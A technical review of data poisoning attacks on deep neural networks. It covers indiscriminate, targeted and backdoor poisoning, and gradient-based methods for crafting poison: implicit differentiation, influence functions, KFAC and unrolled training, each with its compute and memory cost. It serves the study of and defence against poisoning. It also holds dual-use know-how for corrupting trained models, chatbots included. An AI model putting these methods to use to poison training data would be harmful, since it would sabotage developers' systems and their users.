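# Data poisoning attacks on deep neural networks: methods and their computational cost

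## What data poisoning is and how its cost is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model fails in a way the attacker chose. This is possible because developers collect data from sources they do not control. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe attackers who send corrupted samples directly to a chatbot or spam filter, and others who leave them on the web to be scraped. Early attacks worked against simple models such as linear classifiers. Deep neural networks proved harder to poison, and much of the difficulty is computational. To choose poisoned data well, an attacker must work out how it will change the outcome of a long training run, which can take many times as much computation as the run itself.

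### Training a model

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written $w$, and the largest networks have many billions of them. A training set is a collection of inputs paired with labels. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and training is a search for parameters that make the loss on the training set small.

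The search goes by gradient steps. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L(D, w_t)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Most training uses a small batch of examples at each step, not the whole set, and one pass through all the batches is an epoch. For example, Lu and colleagues trained on 42,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, in batches of 1,000 for 100 epochs, which is 42 steps per epoch and 4,200 in total. Retraining from scratch means replacing the parameters with new random ones and repeating all 4,200 steps.

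A poisoned point is a training example that the attacker has added or altered. The poisoning budget, $\varepsilon$, is the number of poisoned points as a fraction of the clean training set, so a budget of 3% on those 42,000 images allows 1,260 poisoned points.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy on test data, and its success is usually measured by the number of percentage points lost. A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy mostly unchanged but makes the model misclassify particular inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels. The attacker therefore has to alter the training data first and the input later. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, so test accuracy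 does not reveal the attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for also reporting the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the behaviour the attacker intended.

Papers use different names for the same type of attack. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" attacks as the same thing, and the US standards agency NIST used the heading "availability poisoning" in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy. Some attacks also fall between the types. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes a targeted attack on a whole class of inputs, which aimed to make a simple digit classifier read 8s as 3s. With 1,000 training images and fewer than 4% poisoned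 points, the attack raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

Indiscriminate attacks are especially hard to carry out on deep networks, because a few poisoned examples have to cause errors on inputs the attacker has never seen. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2.5% of a training set drawn from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, which they ran under the same constraints, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

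Any of these attacks can be done with or without tampering with labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned points keep labels that look correct to a person checking the data.

### Adding points and altering them

Lu and colleagues consider adding points more realistic than altering existing ones, which normally requires access to the developer's database. When an attacker adds points, all the clean data stays, so even a budget of 100% leaves the training set half clean. Engstrom and colleagues instead overwrote 1,000 of 40,000 images, which also removed 1,000 clean examples. This loss hardly matters at 2.5%, but it does at large budgets. Papers also differ in how much an attacker may change a point. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes attackers who may change a point only within fixed bounds from those who may replace it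 with anything.

Poisoning that alters nearly all of the training data is treated as a separate problem, known as unlearnable examples. The poisoner is usually the data's owner, who adds faint noise to each image before publishing it so that nobody can train a useful model on the collection. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, changed no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They write this limit as $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, as is common in this line of work, and it is unrelated to the poisoning budget. With every CIFAR-10 training image altered, the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

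The effect mostly disappears once some of the data is clean. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on only 40% of the clean images still reached 88.56% accuracy, and that adding the other 60% in altered form made almost no difference. The network learned nothing from the altered images but could still learn from the rest. This may not hold for every perturbation, since at least one paper reports the opposite. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives an accuracy of 91.16% for training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 alone and 69.68% after unlearnable examples were added. It is still unwise to apply figures for unlearnable examples to ordinary poisoning, or the reverse. When Lu and colleagues used the output of a well-known method for unlearnable examples as ordinary poison at a 3% budget, a ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy, against 5.54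 for the attack they had designed for that purpose.

### The bilevel problem

An indiscriminate attacker who adds points faces the following problem:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\; w)$$

$D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the poisoned data, and $D_v$ is a validation set of clean examples that the attacker keeps aside to stand in for the unseen test data. In the right-hand part, the developer trains on the clean and poisoned data together and gets parameters $w_*$. The attacker, in the left-hand part, looks for the $D_p$ whose $w_*$ does worst on the validation set. The problem is bilevel because optimizing the poison includes training the model, which is itself an optimization. Targeted and backdoor attacks use the same formulation with a different outer objective, in which the attacker minimizes the loss on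 the chosen inputs, or on inputs with the trigger, after giving them the wrong labels. For unlearnable examples, $D_{tr}$ is omitted because no clean data remains.

Poisoned pixels affect the validation loss $L(D_v, w)$ only by changing the parameters $w$ that training produces. An obvious way to choose the pixels is gradient ascent, which computes how the validation loss changes with each poisoned pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. This fails if $w is held fixed when computing the gradient. The loss then depends only on the validation images and the fixed parameters, so its gradient with respect to the poisoned pixels is zero.

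A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose the "model" is a single number $w$, and training sets it to the average of the training data. Nine clean values average 5, and the attacker adds a tenth value of 15, which moves $w_*$ to 6. The validation loss is $(w - 5)^2$, now equal to 1. That formula does not mention the poisoned value. But raise the poisoned value to 16 and retrain, and $w_*$ becomes 6.1 and the loss 1.21. The attacker needs the derivative that includes the retraining, and the chain rule supplies it:

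$$\frac{d L(D_v, w_*)}{d D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial w_*}\,\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}$$

The left-hand side is the metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's loss with respect to something fixed before training. Other papers call it the hypergradient or outer gradient. The first factor on the right is an ordinary gradient and takes little compute. The second measures how the trained parameters respond to the poison. If training only averaged ten numbers, this factor would be 1/10 for each number. Nobody has a formula for it in a deep network, and with ten million parameters and 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, it has about 30 trillion entries. Practical methods therefore compute only the product of the two factors. Estimating the metagradient by slightly changing each of the three million pixel values in turn and retraining is also impractical,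 because a single estimate would take three million training runs.

The symbol $w_*$ stands for parameters that minimize the training loss, but a deep network has many such settings, and developers generally stop training before reaching any of them exactly. Engstrom and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the trained model as whatever a particular training procedure returns. The first definition leads to computing the metagradient by differentiating the conditions that hold at a minimum, and the second leads to differentiating the steps of training.

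### What the attacker knows

To solve the bilevel problem, an attacker needs some knowledge of its inner half. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the model's architecture (its layout of layers and connections) and the training procedure. A "training-only" attacker lacks the test data and uses a validation set instead. Most of the attacks they compare assume this level. A "training-data-only" attacker has only the training data and is limited to crude methods such as switching labels. Zhao and colleagues use the security terms white-box, grey-box and black-box for full, partial and no inside knowledge. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, which concerns guarantees against poisoning, makes the strongest assumption, that the attacker knows even the parameter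 values at every training step.

An attacker who lacks part of this knowledge develops the poison on a surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the victim, the model the developer finally trains. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish surrogate data, which the attacker gathers from similar sources, from surrogate learners, which replace a training algorithm that is unknown or too hard to attack directly. Even a well-informed attacker's surrogate differs somewhat from the victim, because the attacker can seldom know the victim's random starting parameters.

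How much the gap matters depends on the pair of models. In MNIST experiments by Lu and colleagues, poison made on a convolutional network, the standard type for images, lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 points for poison made on another logistic regression model. Transfer was weak in the other direction. Poison made on logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.27 points, compared with 1.11 for poison made on a matching network. Engstrom and colleagues had to modify their surrogate's training procedure before metagradients became useful, but the resulting poison still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard procedure.

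The choice of surrogate also affects how much computation an attack takes, because the attacker has to train the surrogate but not the victim model. Liu and colleagues used a linear classifier as the surrogate and produced noise for all of CIFAR-10 in about 41 seconds. In the same comparison, a method that trains a deep surrogate to withstand adversarial noise took 54,460 seconds.

### Units of cost

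Most papers report crafting time, the time spent producing the poisoned points, and leave out the time later spent training the victim. The simplest unit is wall-clock hours, the time from start to finish, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of processors. GPU-hours account for this by multiplying the hours by the number of graphics processors used, so eight processors running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. The 54,460 seconds above are just over 15 hours. Liu and colleagues elsewhere report more than 15 GPU-hours for the same method, so it evidently ran on one processor.

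GPU-hours still depend on the make of processor and the quality of the code, but two other units depend on them much less. Equivalent training epochs express the attacker's total computation as a number of ordinary passes over the training set. Engstrom and colleagues similarly count whole training runs. The number of gradient evaluations is how often the attacker computes a gradient on a batch, and it is meaningful only if the batch size and model are stated. Second derivatives complicate this count. A common tool, the Hessian-vector product, multiplies the matrix of second derivatives of the loss by a vector without forming the matrix. Muñoz-González and colleagues approximate it using the difference between two gradients at nearby parameter settings, which takes two evaluations. Engstrom and colleagues put the work of differentiating through a backward pass, which computes the gradient,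 at two to three times that of the backward pass itself.

Peak memory is the largest amount of memory in use at any one moment, so unlike time, it does not add up over a run. If an attack's peak memory exceeds what the hardware has, the attack cannot run on it. Engstrom and colleagues note that recording every operation of training to differentiate through it would take terabytes of memory, even for MNIST.

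For time, a rough formula covers most of the attacks in the literature:

$$\text{crafting cost} \;\approx\; P \times S \times C$$

$P$ is the number of poisoned points, or groups of points, that the attacker handles separately. $S$ is the number of optimization steps for each, and $C$ is the computation needed for one metagradient, including any retraining of the surrogate. As an illustration, an attacker with the earlier budget of 1,260 points might take 50 steps per point, with each metagradient requiring as much computation as three training runs. Handling the points one at a time would then take as much computation as 189,000 training runs. Updating them all together sets $P$ to 1 and reduces the total to 150 training runs.

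This reduction in computation is possible because automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing gradients, needs about as much computation for the derivatives with respect to a million inputs as for the derivative with respect to one. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues reduces $C$ but optimizes one point at a time. Total Gradient Descent Ascent, the method of Lu and colleagues, reduces $P$ to 1, and its running time does not grow with the budget.

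## Gradients from a solved training problem

Once training has reached a minimum of the training loss, an attacker can calculate, without retraining, how the trained parameters $w_*$ would change with the poison. Parameters at a minimum satisfy an equation, and differentiating that equation gives this change. The method is called implicit differentiation because the equation defines $w_*$ without giving an explicit formula for it. Early gradient-based attacks relied on it, and it works well on simple models. Deep networks violate its assumptions, but several attacks on them still use approximate versions.

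### The inverse-Hessian formula

At a minimum the training gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\; w_*) = 0$$

This is the stationarity condition. Suppose the attacker changes a poisoned pixel slightly and retrains. The condition holds again at the new minimum, so the total change in the gradient is zero. Part of that change comes from the pixel itself, with the parameters fixed, and the rest comes from the parameters moving:

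$$B + H\,\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p} = 0$$

$B$ is the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the poisoned pixels, with one row per parameter and one column per pixel. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The equation is a linear system, and its solution is $\partial w_*/\partial D_p = -H^{-1}B$. Putting this into the chain rule gives the metagradient:

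$$\frac{d L(D_v, w_*)}{d D_p} = -\,\nabla_w L(D_v, w_*)^{\top}\, H^{-1} B$$

$B$ describes how much changing each pixel changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts these gradient changes into changes in the trained parameters. The same gradient change moves the parameters a long way in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because moving them further would raise the loss on the other training points.

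The derivation requires a training loss with second derivatives, parameters that sit exactly at a stationary point, and a Hessian that has an inverse.

### A one-parameter example

Take the model $y = wx$ and train it by least squares, with half the squared error as the loss for each point. The clean data are the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), which $w = 1$ fits perfectly. The attacker adds a point at $x_c = 1$ with the label −1. The training gradient is the sum of $x(wx - y)$ over the three points:

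$$(w - 1) + 2(2w - 2) + x_c(w x_c + 1) = 0$$

At $x_c = 1$ this is $6w - 4 = 0$, so $w_* = 0.667$. The Hessian is the derivative of the gradient with respect to $w$, which is 6. $B$ is its derivative with respect to $x_c$, which is $2wx_c + 1 = 2.333$. The formula then gives

$$\frac{dw_*}{dx_c} = -\frac{2.333}{6} = -0.389$$

This model is simple enough to check the result directly. Solving the stationarity condition for $w$ at any $x_c$ gives $w_* = (5 - x_c)/(5 + x_c^2)$, whose slope at $x_c = 1$ is $-14/36 \approx -0.389$, the same value as before.

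Let the attacker's validation set be the single point (1, 1). Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, with gradient $w - 1 = -0.333$, so the metagradient is $(-0.333)(-0.389) = 0.130$. The metagradient is positive, so the attacker should increase $x_c$. Moving $x_c$ to 1.1 and retraining raises the validation loss from 0.0556 to 0.0692. This increase of 0.0136 is close to the metagradient estimate of $0.1 \times 0.130 = 0.0130$.

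Repeated steps take the poisoned point to about 10.5, where $w_*$ is −0.05 and the metagradient is zero. However, an attack that starts at $x_c = -1$ has no direction in which to move the point. The point lies on the line $y = x$, so training returns $w = 1$, where the validation gradient is zero.

### From support vector machines to influence functions

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this reasoning to a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its solution satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend stationarity to problems with constraints. These conditions sort the training points into those on the margin, those that violate it, and those clear of it, which have no effect on the solution. As long as moving the poisoned point slightly keeps every point in the same group, the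 solution changes smoothly. Differentiating the conditions then gives a linear system with one unknown for each point on the margin and one for the boundary's offset, so the system is small with 100 training images.

The attack starts from a copy of a training point with its label switched, then repeatedly takes a small fixed step along the gradient and updates the solution. If the starting point is not deep enough inside the margin, it may drift into the group of points with no effect, and progress stops. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images and 500 for validation. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Part of the increase came from the switched label alone, but the gradient steps added much more. The steps also straightened the lower part of a 7 until it resembled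 a 1.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, arrived at the same formula from robust statistics. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. If the example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\delta$ in the training loss, the same derivation gives

$$\frac{dw_*}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(z, w_*)$$

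Deleting a training example removes its full weight, so the formula also predicts the effect of deletion. In the one-parameter example, it predicts that deleting the poisoned point would raise $w$ from 0.667 to 0.944. The true value is 1; the prediction is off because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and deletion is not one. The version useful to an attacker estimates the effect of altering an example's pixels. Koh and Liang note that this version is mathematically equivalent to the earlier attack on support vector machines.

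"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests a targeted, clean-label attack on Inception v3, an image network trained to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 images. For each test image, the attack altered one training image over 100 steps, retraining the network after each step. The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and altering a single training image changed its answer on 335 of them (57%). Altering two training images raised the figure to 77%, and with ten the attack failed on only one test image. The alterations were so small that saving the images in an ordinary format, which rounds pixel values to 256 levels, would have removed them.

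These results do not show that the formula works on a deep network. Koh and Liang froze every layer of Inception except the last, which made training equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features. If the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, this problem has a single minimum, which training can reach accurately. The attack differentiated through the whole network to get from features back to pixels, but the poison did not change the frozen layers.

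### The cost of the inverse

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. Computing them from $n$ training examples takes time of order $np^2$, and inverting the matrix takes time of order $p^3$. This computation is manageable for logistic regression on MNIST, where the model has 7,840 parameters and the Hessian about 61 million entries. For a network with ten million parameters, the Hessian would have 100 trillion entries and take up 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it would take around $10^{21}$ operations.

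An attacker can avoid both by changing the order of multiplication. The metagradient needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, the validation gradient. Call that product $v$. It solves

$$H v = \nabla_w L(D_v, w_*)$$

and the metagradient is $-v^{\top}B$. The poisoned pixels appear only in that last product, which automatic differentiation computes for all of them together. One linear system is therefore enough for any number of poisoned points, whereas calculating $\partial w_*/\partial D_p$ in full would require solving one for every pixel.

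Conjugate gradient solves the system without forming $H$. It starts from a guess for $v$, computes the remaining error, and moves in a direction that does not undo the progress of earlier moves. Each iteration needs one Hessian-vector product, which takes time of order $np$ over the full training set, like an ordinary gradient. The method stores only a few vectors of length $p$, each of which takes 40 megabytes for ten million parameters.

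The remaining computation depends on the number of iterations. An exact answer takes up to $p$ iterations, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. The number rises as the Hessian becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. If each Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two gradients, 20 iterations on the full training set take about as much as 40 epochs of training. The attacker repeats this work at every step of the attack, in addition to retraining the surrogate after the poison changes.

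Working on samples of the data reduces the cost further. Koh and Liang used a method based on the Neumann series, which writes the inverse as a sum:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \cdots$$

The sum converges only if the curvature is not too large, so users first scale down the loss. Each extra term needs one more Hessian-vector product, which can be estimated from a random training example or small batch instead of the full dataset. On MNIST logistic regression, ten repeats of 5,000 single-example steps gave accurate estimates with less work than one pass through the 55,000 training images. Harder problems take longer, and Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) say in *Better Hessians Matter* that iterative methods often need thousands of steps for decent results.

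Some methods stop after the first term, which amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. In the one-parameter example, this gives −2.333 instead of the true derivative, −0.389. The sign is still right, but with many parameters the direction is also wrong, because the identity matrix scales steep and flat directions equally.

### Why the formula is unreliable for deep networks

Even a small network can take very long to reach a stationary point. Koh and Liang trained one with only 2,616 parameters for 500,000 iterations, and a further 500,000 still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The one-parameter example shows how stopping early distorts the result. A single gradient step from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to $0.1(5 - x_c) = 0.4$, so its true derivative with respect to $x_c$ is −0.1. The inverse-Hessian formula gives −0.3 at $w = 0.4$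 because it describes how a minimum would move, and training has not yet reached one. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the method was unusable in practice for deep networks, partly because training them to the necessary precision would take too long.

The Hessian may also be singular or indefinite. If it is singular, the loss has no curvature in some direction, so the parameters can move in that direction without changing the loss. There is then no unique minimum for the poison to move and no inverse to compute. If the Hessian is indefinite, the loss curves downwards in some directions, and conjugate gradient is not guaranteed to converge. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats this as normal for modern networks and calls the formula undefined there.

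The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible but changes the answer. With $\lambda = 1$, the derivative in the one-parameter example shrinks from −0.389 to −0.333. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. For standard losses this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive $\lambda$ makes it invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) took this approach, and Hong and colleagues report its use on models with 50 billion parameters.

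The standard test of an influence estimate is to delete a training example, retrain, and compare the change in a test loss with the prediction. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples on their small network, which needed damping. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were less accurate on larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 on a small convolutional network but 0.24 on ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10 the estimates were better, with a correlation of 0.46 for ResNet-50.

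Approximating the inverse Hessian was not the main problem. Basu and colleagues also trained a tiny network on the Iris flower dataset, where they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping.

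Retraining can be a noisy way to check influence estimates. On ImageNet (1.2 million photographs), Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between the estimates and the results of retraining. But training for two more epochs on the complete data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing a single photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and attributed part of the poor agreement to the way researchers measure it.

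Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and the effects of retraining to five sources. Most of it came from starting at the trained parameters instead of a random setting, from damping, and from incomplete training. The straight-line approximation and the inexact solution of the linear system contributed much less. Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates accurately predict the effect of a restricted kind of retraining, which they defined as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It removes an example's contribution while penalising changes to the model's other predictions and to its parameters. The table gives the correlation of influence estimates with three measures of the true effect, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

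| Network | Retraining from the random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each experiment deleted only 20 examples, one at a time, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast with the PBRF column is clear. Bae and colleagues suggest that the PBRF is good enough for data poisoning and for finding mislabelled examples. That is doubtful for poisoning, because the victim normally starts from random parameters, where the estimates did worst.

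The deletion tests do not establish whether an attack will work. Removing one clean image barely changes a network, but hundreds of optimized points can change it substantially. An attacker also needs only a direction that raises the validation loss, and can tolerate errors in the gradient's magnitude. However, Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation became much less accurate as they removed more examples. Measuring how much accuracy a victim network loses after retraining is a more direct test.

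### Kronecker-factored hypergradients

Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, ran that test using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a substitute for the inverse Hessian that takes less computation. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced KFAC in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. It then approximates each block as a Kronecker product, a large matrix made by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. One small matrix, $A$, summarises the layer's inputs, and the other, $G$, summarises the gradients at its outputs.

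The saving comes from a property of Kronecker products: inverting the two small matrices inverts the large one. If $V$ is the part of the validation gradient that belongs to a layer, arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the corresponding part of the solution is

$$G^{-1}\, V A^{-1}$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries. The two small matrices have a million entries each. The attacker adds damping to both and inverts them directly, without an iterative solver. For the poisoning experiments, Liao and colleagues built $G$ from the gradients that ordinary training already computes, which avoids an extra backward pass.

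The approximation loses some information because it treats a layer's inputs and gradients as independent, although on real examples they often vary together. Hong and colleagues compared several substitutes for the Hessian on small networks trained on 1,617 digit images. Closer approximations consistently gave better influence estimates, and KFAC was the least accurate of those they tested. Most of its error came from inaccurate values for how strongly the loss curves in each direction. A variant called EK-FAC corrects these values but requires more computation.

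Liao and colleagues added KFAC to Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), an indiscriminate attack that uses the inverse-Hessian formula, and kept the poisoning budget at 3%. They also tested BOME, which avoids second derivatives, and simple label switching. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a retrained victim lost, averaged over five runs, with the crafting time in brackets.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA with Hessian | TGDA with KFAC | BOME | Label switching |
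|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

KFAC made the attack stronger in all three cases, and on the convolutional network it was also about 3.5 times faster. It probably outperformed the Hessian version because that version is approximate too, since an attacker with limited compute can solve a badly conditioned system only roughly. Liao and colleagues demonstrated this effect on linear regression with 100 examples. Ten iterations of conjugate gradient left a relative error of 0.09% with 100 parameters but 7.8% with 500, while KFAC's error stayed at 0.76%. However, this comparison favours KFAC because its only error in linear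 regression comes from random sampling.

The hours can be used to compare methods within the table but can't be converted to GPU-hours, because the paper doesn't describe the hardware used for the poisoning experiments. The victim networks were also small. The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional layers and only 64% accuracy on clean data, and even the strongest attack lowered that accuracy by less than four percentage points.

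The same paper also tests the method on unlearnable examples, with changes of up to 25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Noise made with conjugate gradient took 11.5 hours and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 78.23%. KFAC took 3.8 hours and reduced it to 42.33%. Error minimization, an older method that does not solve a bilevel problem, was faster and more effective than both, taking under half an hour and reducing accuracy to 32.71%.

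Some evidence on how computing time grows with model size comes from a different task. Liao and colleagues used the same kind of metagradient to find mislabelled training data for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. On one dataset, using a single RTX 4090 graphics card, KFAC took 1,988 seconds and conjugate gradient with only three iterations took 4,610. A method that ignored curvature took 1,039 seconds but gave lower accuracy. Reusing the small matrices for several steps saves more time. In a similar experiment on ResNet-18, recomputing them every tenth step cut the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, while test loss rose modestly from 1.24 to 1.35.

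KFAC reduces the computation needed for the inverse and, with damping, guarantees that the inverse exists, but it does not correct for incomplete training. In the poisoning experiments, the surrogate took 20 training steps for each update of the poison, and the attack then applied the formula as though those steps had reached a minimum. Exact metagradients avoid this error by differentiating through the training steps.

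## Gradients through a whole training run

Training by gradient steps is a sequence of arithmetic operations, so an attacker can differentiate through it. Unrolling means writing out the steps as one long calculation and applying the chain rule from the trained model back to the data. This gives the exact derivative of the training procedure's output, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. The two main obstacles are that the calculation needs the parameters from every step, which can take terabytes, and that the exact derivatives of ordinary training runs are often useless for choosing poison.

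### The backward recursion

A poisoned pixel affects each training step in two ways. It changes the gradient computed at that step, and it has already changed the parameters $w_t$ from which the step starts. Differentiating the update rule gives both effects:

$$\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial D_p} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial D_p} \;-\; \eta B_t$$

$H_t$ and $B_t$ are defined as in the inverse-Hessian formula, but computed at $w_t$ on the batch used at step $t$. If a poisoned image is not in the batch, its columns of $B_t$ are zero. The starting parameters $w_0$ do not depend on the poison, so the derivative starts at zero.

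An attacker could carry this derivative forward alongside training, but it has one row per parameter and one column per pixel, which is far too large for a deep network. Reverse differentiation carries only a vector. Let $a_t$ be the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to $w_t$. At the last step $T$ it is the ordinary validation gradient, $a_T = \nabla_w L(D_v, w_T)$. The attacker then works from the last step to the first:

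$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\, a_{t+1}^{\top} B_t, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1} - \eta H_t\, a_{t+1}$$

The running total $g$ starts at zero and ends as the metagradient. The first update adds the direct effect of the poison at step $t$, and the second moves the vector back one step using a Hessian-vector product. The computation needed for the sweep grows with the number of training steps but hardly depends on the number of poisoned pixels.

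The one-parameter example illustrates the recursion. With $x_c = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at $w = 0$, each step sets $w$ to $0.4w + 0.4$. After four steps, $w$ is 0.650 and the validation gradient is −0.350. In the backward pass, the fourth step contributes 0.0788 to the metagradient. The vector is then multiplied by $1 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.4$ at each step, and the third, second and first steps contribute 0.0297, 0.0101 and 0.0022. The total metagradient is 0.121, compared with 0.130 at the minimum.

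If training converges, the recursion and the inverse-Hessian formula agree. Near a minimum, $H_t$ and $B_t$ hardly change, so each step contributes one term of the Neumann series for the inverse Hessian.

### What stopping early costs

The attacker can save computation by training the surrogate for fewer steps. The next table lists the derivative of $w$ with respect to $x_c$ after each step, beside the value from the inverse-Hessian formula at the same $w$.

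| Steps | $w$ | Derivative through the steps | Inverse-Hessian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.100 | −0.300 |
| 2 | 0.560 | −0.220 | −0.353 |
| 3 | 0.624 | −0.300 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0.650 | −0.345 | −0.383 |
| Limit | 0.667 | −0.389 | −0.389 |

Every entry in the third column is exact if the victim stops as early as the surrogate, while the formula's estimate is not. If the victim trains to convergence, an attacker who unrolls one step underestimates the effect of the poison by 74%, and one who unrolls four steps underestimates it by 11%. The formula comes closer to the limit at every stage because this loss has a single minimum and constant curvature. The best method therefore depends on how long the victim trains.

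When a network has millions of parameters, stopping training early also changes the direction of the metagradient. The parameters settle within a few steps along steep directions of the loss but have barely begun to respond along flat ones, so a short run gives the flat directions too little weight.

### The memory problem

The backward sweep needs $H_t$ and $B_t$ at every step, and both depend on $w_t$. It uses the last parameters first, so it can't begin until training finishes. The simplest solution is to save the state at every step and differentiate one step at a time. This takes much less space than recording every operation in training, but still too much for long runs.

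For example, a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which occupy 45 MB at four bytes each. Training with momentum also stores a running average of recent gradients for each parameter, which brings each saved state to about 90 MB. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs in batches of 128 takes 78,200 steps, so saving the state at every step would take about 7 TB.

One remedy, checkpointing, saves only some states and recomputes the others from them. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version, which saves about $\sqrt{T}$ evenly spaced states, or every 280th state in the illustration. The attacker then works backward through the stretches between saved states, recomputing the 280 states in each and differentiating through them. This requires memory for about 560 states at once, or 50 GB, and a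 second pass through training.

### Running training backwards

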